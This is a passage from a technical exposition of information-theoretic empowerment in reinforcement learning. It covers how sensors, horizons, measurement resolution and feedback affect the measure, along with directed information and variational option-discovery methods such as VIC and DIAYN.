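The inequality holds for every option distribution, including the one that is best for the observation, so it also holds for empowerment. The final state is a coarser description of the trajectory, so it can't give a higher score than the trajectory.

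On the perfect panel, an observer who can tell only whether the lit lamp is among the first two or the last two gets 1 bit instead of 2. But a coarser description does not always lose information about the option. In the environment with handwritten digits, an observer told only which digits appeared can infer the option as well as one who sees the images, because the handwriting depends on chance alone.

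*Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky 2026, a working draft) also limits how much empowerment a coarser description can lose. Empowerment measured with the full state exceeds empowerment measured with the observation by at most the greatest uncertainty about the state that the observation can leave. The observer who sees only which pair contains the lit lamp has at most 1 bit of uncertainty about which lamp is lit, and the empowerment measured with that observation is exactly 1 bit lower.

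Changing the sensor can also change where an agent scores highest for control. Klyubin and colleagues placed an agent on an unlimited grid, where at each step it could stay put or move to one of the four neighbouring squares. In five steps it can reach 61 squares, so with a sensor for its own position it scores $\log_2 61 \approx 5.93$ bits. They then added a box that the agent could push. When the sensor showed only the agent's position, every starting square still scored 5.93 bits. When it also showed the box's position, squares near the box scored more, up to 7.79 bits, or about 221 combinations of agent and box positions.

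The second sensor lets the agent tell apart more of the states of the world that it was already producing. As Salge and colleagues point out, it does not let the agent produce any more states. If the agent can't move the box, seeing it adds nothing, since its position is always the same. Squares near the box score slightly less with either sensor, down to 5.86 bits, because the box blocks the way to a few squares.

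More detailed outcomes are not always better for measuring control. Wilson and colleagues found that a standard software version of their maze has 24 possible observations, which also record the agent's position. Going left and going right then produce different observations even if both lead to a shock, so empowerment is already at its maximum before the agent visits the cue. They suggest counting only the kinds of observation the agent has preferences about, since empowerment can otherwise include outcomes unrelated to any goal.

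In the extreme case, the outcome includes a record of the choice. Suppose a panel has four buttons, none connected to a lamp, and a camera films the agent's finger. The film shows which button the agent pressed, so the score is 2 bits even though no lamp lights. Salge and colleagues describe the same problem for an agent that can sense all its past actions. Every sequence of actions then counts as a different outcome, so the agent's empowerment is the same everywhere, whatever its actions do to the world.

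### How far ahead to look

The score also depends on how many steps the agent takes before the observer looks. Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for each cell of a 100-cell maze. With one step, the values ranged from 1 bit (two reachable cells) to 2.32 bits (five). With ten steps, they ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, and from the best-placed cell the agent could reach 85 cells.

Salge and colleagues point out that with a horizon of one step, an agent in a room whose walls are one step away can have the same empowerment as an agent in an open field. With a horizon of 100 steps, an agent in the maze could reach any of the 100 cells from any other, so every starting position would have an empowerment of $\log_2 100 \approx 6.64$ bits. Empowerment therefore doesn't reflect walls further off when the horizon is very short, or differences in how hard places are to leave when it is very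 long.

Tsiokos compared two versions of the ring that look identical over one move. In one, the effect of a move depended on when the agent made it, so going right and then left could have different results from going left and then right. Median empowerment for one move was 1.05 bits in both versions. For two moves, it was 1.66 bits where the order mattered and 1.12 bits where it didn't.

Looking further ahead does not always raise the score. In Tsiokos's version without the effect of order, the median fell from 1.12 bits at two moves to 1.07 at five. The score can't fall on Klyubin and colleagues' grid with no box, because the agent can always reach a square early and wait there. For moving robots, Daubt and Redder (2026) warn in *C-STEP* that if the horizon is too long, every path may end in a collision, which leaves the robot with no empowerment. If it is too short, the calculation reflects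 little of the surroundings. They set the horizon to the worst-case time the robot needs to stop from its top speed.

When the inputs are options with their own termination conditions, those conditions set the horizon. In one of their grid experiments, Gregor and colleagues ended each option with probability 0.05 at every step, so options lasted 20 steps on average. An agent whose options last longer may score higher only because it had more time to act.

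### How finely to measure

If positions are continuous and there is no noise, empowerment is usually infinite. Suppose an agent can place a pointer exactly where it wants on a rail one metre long, and an observer reads its position from a ruler without error. If the ruler is marked in centimetres, the observer can distinguish about 100 positions and empowerment is 6.64 bits. If it is marked in millimetres, the observer can distinguish about 1,000 positions and empowerment is 9.97 bits. Each tenfold increase in the ruler's precision adds 3.32 bits, so empowerment grows without limit as the ruler gets finer.

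Jung and colleagues keep the values finite by adding a small amount of random noise to simulations that would otherwise have none. They interpret the noise as a limit on how precisely the agent can act or its sensors can measure. Each value then depends on how much noise they add.

Daubt and Redder instead use the logarithm of the volume of the region that the agent can reach. An agent that can move the pointer along the whole rail scores 1 bit more than one that can use only half of it, whether the unit is a metre or a centimetre. The individual scores, however, are 0 and −1 in metres and 6.64 and 5.64 in centimetres. Daubt and Redder only need to compare scores, because their purpose is to train simulated robots to stay in places from which they can move safely.

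In other comparisons, the resolution can determine which agent scores higher. Suppose a knob slides a pointer anywhere within one centimetre, and a switch places another pointer on one of four marks 20 centimetres apart. At a resolution of one centimetre, the knob has one distinguishable result and scores zero, while the switch scores 2 bits. At a resolution of one millimetre, the knob has about ten results and scores 3.32 bits, while the switch still scores 2. The switch would score zero if control were measured by volume, since four points have no length. We therefore have to choose which differences matter before we can compare how much control the knob and the switch give.

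### One occasion and many

Salge and colleagues describe channel capacity as the maximum rate at which a sender can transmit information reliably over a noisy channel. This description rests on Shannon's coding theorem, and "reliably" refers to many uses of the channel.

The noisy panel has a capacity of 1.37 bits per press. The agent and the observer can agree on a list of long sequences of presses that are different enough for the observer to tell them apart despite the usual number of wrong lamps. With $n$ presses, the list can contain nearly $2^{1.37n}$ sequences, and the chance that the observer confuses them falls toward zero as $n$ grows.

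Any button on the noisy panel can light any lamp, so no two buttons can be told apart with certainty from a single press. Even if the agent uses only buttons 1 and 2, the observer's best guess is wrong about one time in fifteen.

Two panels with the same capacity can also differ greatly in what they allow in a single use. On a panel with crossed wires, each of the four buttons lights its own lamp half the time and the next lamp the other half, where lamp 1 counts as the next lamp after lamp 4. On a panel with loose wires, each button lights its own lamp 81% of the time and otherwise lights one of the other three at random. Both panels have a capacity of about 1 bit.

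With crossed wires, an agent can send a yes-or-no message in one press without error, because button 1 lights only lamp 1 or 2 and button 3 lights only lamp 3 or 4. But if the agent needs lamp 1, no button lights it more than half the time. With loose wires, the agent gets lamp 1 on 81% of its attempts, but it has no pair of buttons that an observer can always tell apart.

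## Control with and without feedback

On the faulty panels, a single press decided which lamp lit, so the agent could not correct a mistake. An option that lasts several steps lets it correct mistakes, but only if it responds to what happens while the option runs. In an *open-loop* option, all the actions are fixed in advance, while in a *closed-loop* option, each action depends on what has happened so far. The same agent in the same place can score near zero with open-loop options and near the maximum with closed-loop ones.

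### A light with two switches

A staircase light has one switch upstairs and one downstairs, and flipping either one toggles the light. An agent upstairs sees that the light is off, chooses an option and walks to the upstairs switch. Meanwhile, someone downstairs flips the downstairs switch with probability ½. The final state is whether the light is on when the agent is done.

If the agent has to decide before it sets off and can't look again, it has two options, "flip" and "don't flip". If it flips, the light ends up on when the person downstairs did nothing and off when they flipped too. If it doesn't flip, the light ends up on when they flipped and off when they did nothing. With either option the light is on half the time, so an observer who sees it learns nothing about the agent's choice, and the mutual information is $1 - 1 = 0$ bits. It stays zero however often the agent uses each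 option, so the agent's empowerment is also zero.

If the agent can see whether the light is on when it reaches the switch, it can have the options "leave the light on" and "leave the light off". With either option, it flips the switch only if the light isn't already in the chosen state. The light's final state then shows which option the agent chose, so the score is 1 bit, the maximum for two final states.

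Looking matters less when the other person is predictable. If they flip the light with probability 0.1, an agent that doesn't look can score 0.53 bits, the same as for the friend who misreports a coin toss one time in ten. If they never flip it, the agent scores the full bit, because it knows whether the light will be on. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig point out in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) that being able to respond to events can never lower empowerment, because an agent that is free to respond can also follow a fixed sequence of actions.

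An observer can infer the looking agent's option from the outcome, but not its action. Whether the agent wants the light on or off, it flips the switch on half of all occasions. Someone who finds the light on therefore knows that the agent wanted it on, but not whether it flipped the switch.

### A grid with traps

Gregor and colleagues built a simulated grid in which it is dangerous to act without looking. A narrow corridor leads into an open square with cells colored like a chessboard. On cells of one color, the agent can safely move only left or right, and on cells of the other, only up or down. Any other action, including staying put, sends the agent to a corner from which it has only a small chance of escaping at each step. Even a safe move sometimes fails and leaves the agent where it was.

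These failures make open-loop options perform poorly here. Suppose permitted moves succeed four times in five and the agent starts on a white cell. It can safely move right first. It is then probably on a black cell, so its best second action is to move up. But one time in five the first move fails, and moving up then sends the agent to the corner. Each later action carries the same risk, so even the safest sequence of six actions avoids the corner with a probability of only $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$.

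Gregor and colleagues used the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to calculate the exact open-loop empowerment of every cell for sequences of one to six actions. Empowerment was highest in the corridor. In the square it was low and fell as the sequences got longer, because more of them ended in the same corner, where an observer can't tell them apart. The agent also can't reach a cell early and wait there, as it could on Klyubin and colleagues' open grid, because waiting is also a mistake on the chessboard.

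An agent that can see its cell always has a safe move, so it never has to end up in the corner, and the agent that Gregor and colleagues trained with closed-loop options did learn to travel around the square. They write that closed-loop empowerment in the square grows quadratically with option length. The number of cells within reach grows this way, but the score in bits grows only as the logarithm of that number. An agent looking for the place with the most control would therefore go to the corridor if it measured control with open-loop options, but to the middle of the square if it used closed-loop ones. Gregor and colleagues conclude that open-loop options are unsuitable even for measuring empowerment. They compare the square to a city, which people can cross quite safely while watching the traffic but not by following a list of steps written in advance.

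In the same 2016 paper, they compared the two kinds of option in grids without traps, where the environment pushed the agent in a random direction after each step. One agent could respond to its position as it moved, and the other could not. The table gives the effective number of final states each agent achieved after training.

| Grid | Option length | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
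| Open, 6 × 6 | 6 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Open, 6 × 6 | 12 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Open, 10 × 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 12.6 |
| Open, 10 × 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Four rooms, 9 × 9 | 9 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| Four rooms, 15 × 15 | 15 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| Four rooms, 25 × 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

The gap widens with the size of the grid, reaching 3.3 bits in the largest one. Doubling the length of the options hardly helps the open-loop agent, because each extra step also brings an extra push. But feedback doesn't cancel the noise completely. In a four-room grid of the same size without pushes, an agent with options of the same length achieved about 403 effective states, compared with 45.9 here. An agent can correct for earlier pushes, but this uses up steps, and the last push comes after its last action. The figures also depend on how well each agent learned, so they don't show the most that either kind of option could achieve.

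### When actions react to the world

Feedback also makes it harder to measure control from a record of actions. Suppose a wire comes loose, so that the upstairs switch does nothing, but the agent still flips it whenever it finds the light off. An observer who sees the final light can tell whether the agent flipped the switch, so the mutual information between flip and light is 1 bit. But this is because the light determined whether the agent flipped the switch, and the flip had no effect on the light. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it can't show whether the flip affected the light or the light affected the flip. Raginsky (2011), in *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus*, quotes the information theorist James Massey: "statistical dependence, unlike causality, has no inherent directivity."

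A score based on options avoids the problem if the experimenter draws the option at random before anything happens, because nothing can then influence the draw. With the loose wire, "leave the light on" and "leave the light off" both lead to a lit staircase half the time, so the score is correctly zero.

For sequences of actions, Massey proposed a different remedy in 1990. Suppose the agent takes actions $A_1, \dots, A_n$ and each action $A_i$ comes just before the state $S_i$. The *directed information* from actions to states is

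$$I(A_{1:n} \to S_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i}; S_i \mid S_{1:i-1}),$$

where $A_{1:i}$ stands for the first $i$ actions. Each term measures how much the actions taken so far reveal about the next state, beyond what the earlier states already reveal. As *Fundamental Inequalities and Identities Involving Mutual and Directed Informations in Closed-Loop Systems* (2013) explains, ordinary mutual information is a similar sum, but every term contains the whole sequence of actions:

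$$I(A_{1:n}; S_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:n}; S_i \mid S_{1:i-1}).$$

It therefore also counts information about $S_i$ from later actions. These actions can't have affected $S_i$, but the agent may have chosen them in response to it.

The difference between the two sums is exactly the information that flows from states to later actions. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, call this the conservation law of directed information:

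$$I(A_{1:n}; S_{1:n}) = I(A_{1:n} \to S_{1:n}) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} I(S_{1:i-1}; A_i \mid A_{1:i-1}).$$

If the agent never reacts to the states, the last sum is zero and directed information equals mutual information. If the agent does react, mutual information can overestimate the flow of information from actions to states, as *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* (2012) points out.

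On the staircase, the agent always walks to the switch in the same way, so only whether it flips the switch carries information. The flow from flip to light is the information the flip gives about the light's final state to someone who already knows its initial state. The flow from light to flip is the information the initial state gives about whether the agent will flip the switch. The table gives both flows, in bits, for four agents that look at the light before they act.

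| Agent | Light to flip | Flip to light (directed information) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a disconnected switch whenever the light is off | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always leaves the light on | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves it on nine times in ten, otherwise off | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Leaves it on or off equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Mutual information is 1 bit in every row, including the one where the switch does nothing. Directed information is zero for that agent, but it is also zero for the agent that always leaves the light on, although its switch works and it always gets what it wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues explain that directed information counts only variation in the actions that affects the states. An agent with one fixed aim always reacts to the light in the same way, so anyone who knows whether the light was on beforehand learns nothing more from the agent's action.

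In the last three rows, the directed information equals the mutual information between option and final light. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general version of this for an agent that pursues one of several goals. The mutual information between goal and trajectory is at most the directed information from actions to trajectory, and the two are equal if the agent's goal and the past determine its actions. They could not use the ordinary data-processing inequality, because the actions depend on earlier states as well as on the goal. The staircase shows how an argument from that inequality can fail. The agent's option affects the light only through its flip, but the final light carries 1 bit of information about the option and none about the flip.

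Directed information, however, can't replace the record of options. An agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to flip, without looking at the light, produces the same pattern of lights and flips as the agent in the last row. Its directed information is also 1 bit, because someone who saw the light before and after would know whether it had flipped. That is relevant to whether such an agent has influence. But the final light alone reveals 1 bit about the option of the agent that looks, and nothing about whether the other agent chose to flip.

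### Empowerment with feedback and plasticity

According to Abel and colleagues, Capdepuy extended the original, open-loop definition of empowerment in 2011 to include policies that respond to events. The extended version is the highest directed information from actions to observations that any policy in a given set achieves. In *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025) developed another version that takes feedback into account. They report that it copes better with noise in delicate situations and can transfer solutions from deterministic problems to noisy and sometimes hostile versions of them. They call this effect "empowerment cushioning".

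Abel and colleagues also define an agent's *plasticity*, the directed information in the opposite direction, from its observations to its actions. It measures how much the agent's observations affect what it does. An agent that follows a fixed sequence of actions has a plasticity of zero. The definitions treat agent and environment alike, so the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. Hadi's summary of a talk by Abel, *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, illustrates this with musicians playing together. A violinist's empowerment is her effect on what the others play, and her plasticity is their effect on what she plays.

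Abel and colleagues prove that the sum of an agent's empowerment and plasticity over any one period has an upper limit, so the two can't both be at their maximum. The limit depends on the length of the period and on how many different actions and observations are possible. In one of their examples, a mouse moves through a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light, and the levers become steadily more reliable from the first room to the last. In the first room the lever never works and the light changes at random, so the mouse has no control but always has something new to react to. In the last room the lever always works, so the mouse has full control but learns nothing new from the light.

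The limit applies to the sum of plasticity and empowerment, so it doesn't conflict with the trap grid, where the agent had more control because it reacted to what it saw. As Abel explained in the talk, an agent that is low on both can increase one without giving up any of the other. An agent can also be highly plastic in one period and highly empowered in the next.

An agent can have a plasticity of zero and still act on what it sees. On the staircase, the agent that wants the light on or off equally often always looks before it acts. But it flips the switch half the time whether the light is on or off, so the light alone doesn't help predict its action. Its plasticity as an agent is therefore zero, even though the light fully determines its action for a given option.

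Abel and colleagues also show that plasticity is always zero in a deterministic environment, because the agent's actions fully determine what it observes. For the same reason, feedback can't raise empowerment there, since an agent that knows how the environment works can already predict what it will observe.

### Keeping an outcome constant

The agent that always leaves the light on does the same kind of job as a thermostat. A good thermostat set permanently to 20 °C keeps the room at that temperature in all weathers by turning the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. The final temperature then has zero entropy, so an observer can't infer any choice from it, and the score is zero. The temperature also doesn't show how much heating the room needed.

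An owner who sets the thermostat to 18 °C or 22 °C with equal probability scores 1 bit, because anyone who reads the thermometer can tell which setting the owner picked. With four equally likely settings, the score is 2 bits. In these cases the owner is the agent, the settings are the options, and the thermostat carries out the option the owner selects.

A heater without a thermostat gives its owner much less control. Suppose its low and high settings warm the room to 18 °C and 22 °C on an average day, but the weather is equally likely to make the room 4 degrees colder, make it 4 degrees warmer or leave it unchanged. The low setting then gives 14, 18 or 22 °C and the high setting 18, 22 or 26 °C. A reading of 14 or 26 °C identifies the setting, but a reading of 18 or 22 °C, which occurs two-thirds of the time, leaves the observer with 1 bit of uncertainty, so the score is only ⅓ of a bit.

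The thermostat makes each setting's result precise, but the results vary only if the owner changes the setting. The observer's test therefore gives a thermostat that nobody adjusts the same score as a broken one. Empowerment uses the best distribution over the settings, so the owner of a working two-setting thermostat has 1 bit even if they never touch it. If the thermostat has only one setting, empowerment is zero too.

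### How much a controller has to sense

To measure how well a device keeps something constant, we can instead ask how much it reduces uncertainty about the outcome. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, consider a system that starts in a state $X$ and a controller that takes an action $C$, after which the system is in a state $X'$. The entropy that the controller removes is $\Delta H = H(X) - H(X')$. They prove that

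$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X; C),$$

where $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is the most entropy that a controller could remove without sensing the state. Each bit of information about the state therefore lets a controller remove at most one additional bit of entropy. In the longer paper *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, the open-loop maximum covers every possible distribution of starting states. This matters because sensing narrows down the possible states, and an action may remove more entropy from the narrower range than it would have removed from the original one.

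Touchette and Lloyd's own example has the same structure as the staircase light. The system has two states, and the controller can either leave the state alone or reverse it. The light is equally likely to be on or off when the agent reaches it, so $H(X) = 1$ bit. An agent that doesn't look can't change these odds, whether or not it flips the switch, so $\Delta H_{\text{open}} = 0$. If the agent looks and flips the switch only when the light is off, its action shares 1 bit with the initial state. The light then always ends up on, so its final entropy is zero and the agent has removed 1 bit, the most the limit allows.

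The agent needs to sense the light's state only because its switch reverses it. A master switch that always turned the light off would remove the same bit without any sensing. Sensing is also not enough by itself, since the agent with the disconnected switch shares 1 bit with the light but removes no entropy. The measure does not depend on whether the agent gets the result it wanted, because an agent that always left the staircase dark would remove as much entropy as one that always left it lit. Touchette and Lloyd describe the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite for control, but not as all that control requires.

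In a chaotic system, small differences between states grow quickly, and every action available to the controller may increase uncertainty about the state. If every action doubles the range of possible states at each step, entropy rises by at least 1 bit per step when the controller can't sense the state. By Touchette and Lloyd's inequality, the controller would have to sense at least 1 bit per step to keep the entropy from growing.

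An agent that senses imperfectly has only partial control. Suppose the agent sees the staircase light through frosted glass and misjudges it one time in ten. Its action then shares 0.53 bits with the state of the light. If it always tries to leave the light on, it succeeds nine times in ten, so the light's final state has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The agent has removed 0.53 bits, which is again exactly the limit. If it tries to leave the light on or off equally often, the final state has an entropy of 1 bit overall and 0.47 bits given either option. An observer of the light therefore learns 0.53 bits about which option the agent chose, as much as the agent learned about the light through the glass.

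## Estimating identifiability with a learned guesser

The scores for the panels and the staircase light came from known probabilities. For a robot in an unfamiliar building, nobody knows the probability that each option leads to each final state. An experimenter can still run trials in which the agent follows a randomly chosen option and an observer tries to identify the option from the final state. Gregor and colleagues used a learned program as the observer. Their *option inference function*, or guesser, takes the starting and final states and assigns a probability $q(\Omega \mid s_0, s_f)$ to each option.

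### Scoring the guesser

In the reverse form, the mutual information is option entropy minus confusion. The experimenter knows the option entropy, having decided how often to draw each option, so only the confusion is missing. To estimate it, the experimenter notes in each trial the probability that the guesser gave to the option the agent really followed, and averages the logarithms:

$$I_q = H(\Omega \mid s_0) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(\Omega \mid s_0, s_f)\right].$$

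If the guesser's probabilities match those from Bayes' rule, $I_q$ equals the true mutual information $I$. Otherwise it is lower. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$I - I_q = \sum_{s_f} p(s_f \mid s_0) \sum_\Omega p(\Omega \mid s_0, s_f) \log_2 \frac{p(\Omega \mid s_0, s_f)}{q(\Omega \mid s_0, s_f)}.$$

The inner sum is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the true probabilities and the guesser's, and the outer sum averages it over final states. (The appendix by Gregor and colleagues misprints the weight as the probability of the state given the option.) Since $\ln x \le x - 1$ for every positive $x$, the average of $\ln (q/p)$ under $p$ is at most the sum of the $q$s minus the sum of the $p$s, which is zero or less. The divergence is the average of $\ln (p/q)$, which has the opposite sign, so it is never negative. $I_q$ is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information, known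 as the *variational* bound because the experimenter can vary $q$ to bring it closer to the true value.

On the noisy panel, where each button lights its own lamp nine times in ten, the true score is 1.37 bits. The table gives the scores of five guessers that have learned the wiring to different degrees.

| Probability given to the matching button | To each other button | Score $I_q$, in bits |
|---|---|---|
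| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.033 | 1.37 |
| 0.97 | 0.01 | 1.30 |
| 0.999 | 0.0003 | 0.84 |

The last four guessers all favour the same button and are right equally often. Their scores differ because the logarithm heavily penalises a guesser for being nearly certain and wrong. A guesser that has learned the wrong wiring, and gives 0.9 to the button next to the right one, scores −2.75 bits. Mutual information can't be negative, so that score reflects the guesser's mistake and is not evidence about the agent. A low score can therefore mean either that the agent has little control or that the guesser is poor.

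The bound holds on average over all possible trials but can fail on a particular sample. A guesser that had memorised photographs of ten final states could identify the option that led to each, even if the agent controlled nothing. The experimenter therefore has to test the guesser on new trials.

Modhe and colleagues derived a limit from the other side. An option can affect the world only through the agent's actions, so

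$$I(\Omega; s_f \mid s_0) \le \sum_t I(\Omega; A_t \mid S_t, s_0).$$

On the noisy panel, the agent's only action is to press the chosen button, which reveals the full 2 bits about the agent's choice. The true score therefore lies between the guesser's score and 2 bits. These limits can be far apart, because the upper limit would be 2 bits even if the buttons were disconnected.

### Training the agent and the guesser together

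Gregor and colleagues used the bound to teach an agent its options as well as to score them. Their first algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Draw an option from the option distribution $p(\Omega \mid s_0)$.
2. Let the agent follow that option's policy until it stops in a final state $s_f$.
3. Adjust the guesser so that it gives a higher probability to the option the agent followed.
4. Give the agent the reward $\log q(\Omega \mid s_0, s_f) - \log p(\Omega \mid s_0)$.
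5. Adjust the policy by reinforcement learning to earn more of this reward, and make options that earned a high reward more likely.

The next round starts where the last one ended. On average, the reward equals $I_q$, so the agent gets more reward as its options become easier to tell apart. The program also keeps a running estimate of the reward expected from each starting state and subtracts it from the actual reward to make learning steadier. This estimate also measures the agent's control in that state.

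At first the options' labels mean nothing, and all the options produce much the same behaviour. Suppose option 7 happens to end on the left slightly more often than the others. The guesser learns to guess option 7 when the agent ends on the left, so the agent gets more reward for going left when it follows option 7. Small accidental differences like this grow into a mapping between options and outcomes that the agent and the guesser share.

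In the first test, the agent had 30 equally likely options in the noisy grid described earlier. Its maximum reward was $\ln 30 \approx 3.4$ nats, which it would receive if the guesser identified the option with certainty. After training, different options led to different small areas of the grid, and the guesser could usually infer the option from where the agent stopped.

Gregor and colleagues got this algorithm to work with a small number of options and a linear guesser and policy, but it failed when they substituted neural networks. They suggest it failed because the reward was too noisy and kept changing as the guesser learned. They got better results by alternating between training the policy with the reward fixed and training the guesser with the policy fixed. With a continuous range of options, only some runs succeeded.

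### Guessing actions from the final observation

The second algorithm has no separate list of options. One network, the policy $\pi$, chooses each action $a_t$ from the history so far, $\tau_t$. Another network, the guesser, receives the same history together with the final observation $x_f$, and assigns probabilities to the actions the agent might have taken at each step. The reward for the whole path is

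$$r = \sum_t \log \frac{q(a_t \mid \tau_t, x_f)}{\pi(a_t \mid \tau_t)}.$$

Suppose an agent on a line takes two steps, each left or right with equal probability. If it ends two squares to the left, both steps must have been to the left. The guesser gives each step probability 1, while the policy gave it ½, so the path scores 2 bits. If the agent ends where it began, the first step could have been in either direction, so that step scores 0 bits. Given the first step, the second is certain and adds 1 bit. Half of all paths end at the start, so the average score is 1.5 bits, which is also the entropy of the final position. The agent could raise the average to 1.585 bits by ending in each of the three places equally often.

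An action such as "step left" has the same meaning throughout training, unlike the label "option 7", so the guesser has a stable target. Even random wandering is useful for training, since each trial is an example of how to reach the place where it ended. Gregor and colleagues therefore added exploratory trials that train only the guesser. The second algorithm also removes the limit that a fixed list of options places on the score.

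With this algorithm, they obtained the following results in 2016. The last column is the effective number of final states.

| World | Actions per path | Score, in nats | Effective states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, 25 × 25 grid | 25 | 6.0 | 403 |
| Three-dimensional scene, seen as images | 12 | 5.4 | 221 |
| 6 × 6 grid with three blocks to push | 15 | 7.1 | about 1,200 |
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 10 | 4.6 | 99.5 |

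In the four rooms, an agent acting at random for 25 steps typically ends about five squares from where it started and rarely gets through the narrow doors. The trained agent went straight through the doors and ended almost equally often on each square within reach, which is necessary for the maximum score in a world without noise.

The grid with blocks has 36 squares, so the agent's position alone could account for at most 36 states. The other states came from moving the blocks. Early in training the agent learned only to move around, and the score rose further when it began to push the blocks.

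In the world of digits, the agent saw only unlabeled images. It had to discover which differences between images its actions could produce, and it still came close to the maximum of 100 effective states. In another test, two points moved at random around the four rooms. The agent could see them but not affect them, and its score was the same with and without them.

Gregor and colleagues also placed a reward in a 15 × 15 version of the four rooms after the agent had practised there without one. The agent learned to collect the reward significantly faster than an agent with no practice. The scores in the table are the program's running estimates, so any weakness in the guesser affects them too.

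### When chance helps decide the outcome

Kwon (2020), in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited*, argued that the second algorithm's reward is biased in stochastic worlds. Kwon treats the whole path, including the states the agent passes through, as the option. The mutual information between this path and the final state is the average of

$$\sum_t \left[\log \frac{p(a_t \mid \tau_t, s_f)}{p(a_t \mid \tau_t)} + \log \frac{p(s_{t+1} \mid \tau_t, a_t, s_f)}{p(s_{t+1} \mid \tau_t, a_t)}\right].$$

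The first fraction concerns the agent's actions, and the second concerns how the world responded to them. The 2016 reward leaves out the second fraction. This makes no difference in a deterministic world, where that fraction is always 1, but it does in a stochastic one.

The algebra is right, but the missing part measures the contribution of chance. Suppose the agent on the line takes only one step, and a gust of wind then moves it one square, with left and right equally likely. Each final position is as likely as it was when the agent chose both steps. An observer can tell which way the agent stepped if it ends two squares from the start, but not if it ends back at the start, so the final position gives an average of half a bit of information about the agent's choice. The 2016 reward also averages half a bit. Kwon's version averages 1.5 bits because it includes 1 bit from the gust.

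The path includes the final state, so knowing the path removes all uncertainty about the result. Kwon's score therefore always equals the entropy of the final states, regardless of what produced them. In the world of digits, using this score would mean attributing the handwriting to the agent, which could bring the agent's score to 31.7 bits instead of 6.6.

Kwon proposed two corrections, which train extra networks to predict the world's responses with and without knowledge of the final state. The original and corrected algorithms all reached the maximum in deterministic worlds, but only the corrected versions did in stochastic ones. In a 15 × 15 grid with 35 small rooms, where the agent could move only up, down or right, the original algorithm failed to reach the far rooms. But Kwon measured success by how evenly the final states were spread, which overstates the agent's control over reaching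 a room if it gets there only when chance allows.

The correction was still useful for finding rewards. Kwon offered 100 points for one special room and 1 point for any other, with a small penalty for each step. The agent trained with the original algorithm went to the closest room. An agent trained with one of the corrections headed for the special room, and went to the nearest ordinary one if chance made the special room unreachable.

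### Why new places score badly

Gregor and colleagues reported another problem with their first algorithm, which arises even without noise. A new place might allow the agent to add an option, but the guesser has not yet learned which option leads there. Božić and colleagues give the rewards for an agent with $N$ equally likely options. The agent earns $\log N$ in a place where the guesser identifies the right option with certainty. It earns $\log(1/N) + \log N = 0$ in a new place where the guesser spreads its probability equally across the options. With 30 options, these rewards are 3.4 nats and 0. If the guesser is confidently wrong and gives the right option a probability of only 1%, the reward falls to −1.2 nats.

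A poor guesser can therefore limit an agent's control as well as underestimate it. The low reward teaches the agent to stay away from the new place, so the guesser gets no more examples from it and the agent never acquires the control it could have had there.

Božić and colleagues don't regard this as a flaw in the measure. An agent has control where it knows which option produces which result, so in their view it should prefer familiar places and be neutral about new ones. Their position makes sense for measuring what an agent can do now, but it is less convincing for a training method meant to discover everything the agent could learn to do.

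### Later methods for discovering options

*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) changed the first algorithm in three ways to make it work on simulated robots. The new method, DIAYN, shows the guesser every state along the way, not just the last, which gives the agent more frequent feedback. It rewards each option for acting as randomly as possible while remaining recognisable, which makes the options differ more from each other. It also keeps all options equally likely throughout training. When the program adjusts these probabilities, options that are already distinctive get more practice and the others get almost none. In a comparison on a simulated running robot, the 2016 method soon used only a handful of options.

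DIAYN learned to make its robots run, hop and flip without any reward for a task. But a high score did not guarantee useful behaviour. Božić and colleagues trained it with 50 options and reproduced its success on a one-legged hopping robot, where most options kept the robot balanced or moving. On the two-legged "half cheetah", none of the 50 options did anything comparable. The guesser identified them very well even though the robot only held a pose, in some cases lying on its back.

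Holding still is a good solution to the problem the program was given. Seventeen numbers describe the half cheetah's state, so it can easily reach many distinguishable poses. A fall ends the episode for the hopping robot but not for the half cheetah. Božić and colleagues also blame DIAYN's practice of using one option for a whole episode. In the 2016 algorithm, each option starts where the last one ended, so if an agent got stuck on its back, its options would be hard to tell apart and its reward would drop.

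Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, examine which behaviours this kind of training can find. They describe each policy by the share of time it spends in each state and show that maximising mutual information favours the policies furthest from the average. Some policies that would be best for a particular task are never far enough from the average to be learned, however many options the agent may learn.

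For example, a panel might have three buttons and three lamps. Buttons 1 and 2 each light their own lamp 80% of the time and each of the other two lamps 10% of the time. Button 3 lights lamp 3 only 20% of the time, and lamps 1 and 2 40% each. Someone who wants lamp 3 should press button 3, which doubles their chances. But the distribution over buttons with the highest mutual information, 0.45 bits, gives button 3 zero probability because its results are too similar to the average of the other two.

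Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine also prove that the method gives the best starting point for an agent that must then adapt to the least favourable task. This starting point is the time spent in each state, averaged over the learned options. The proof assumes an idealised kind of adaptation that penalises moving away from the starting point and ignores the difficulty of collecting data.

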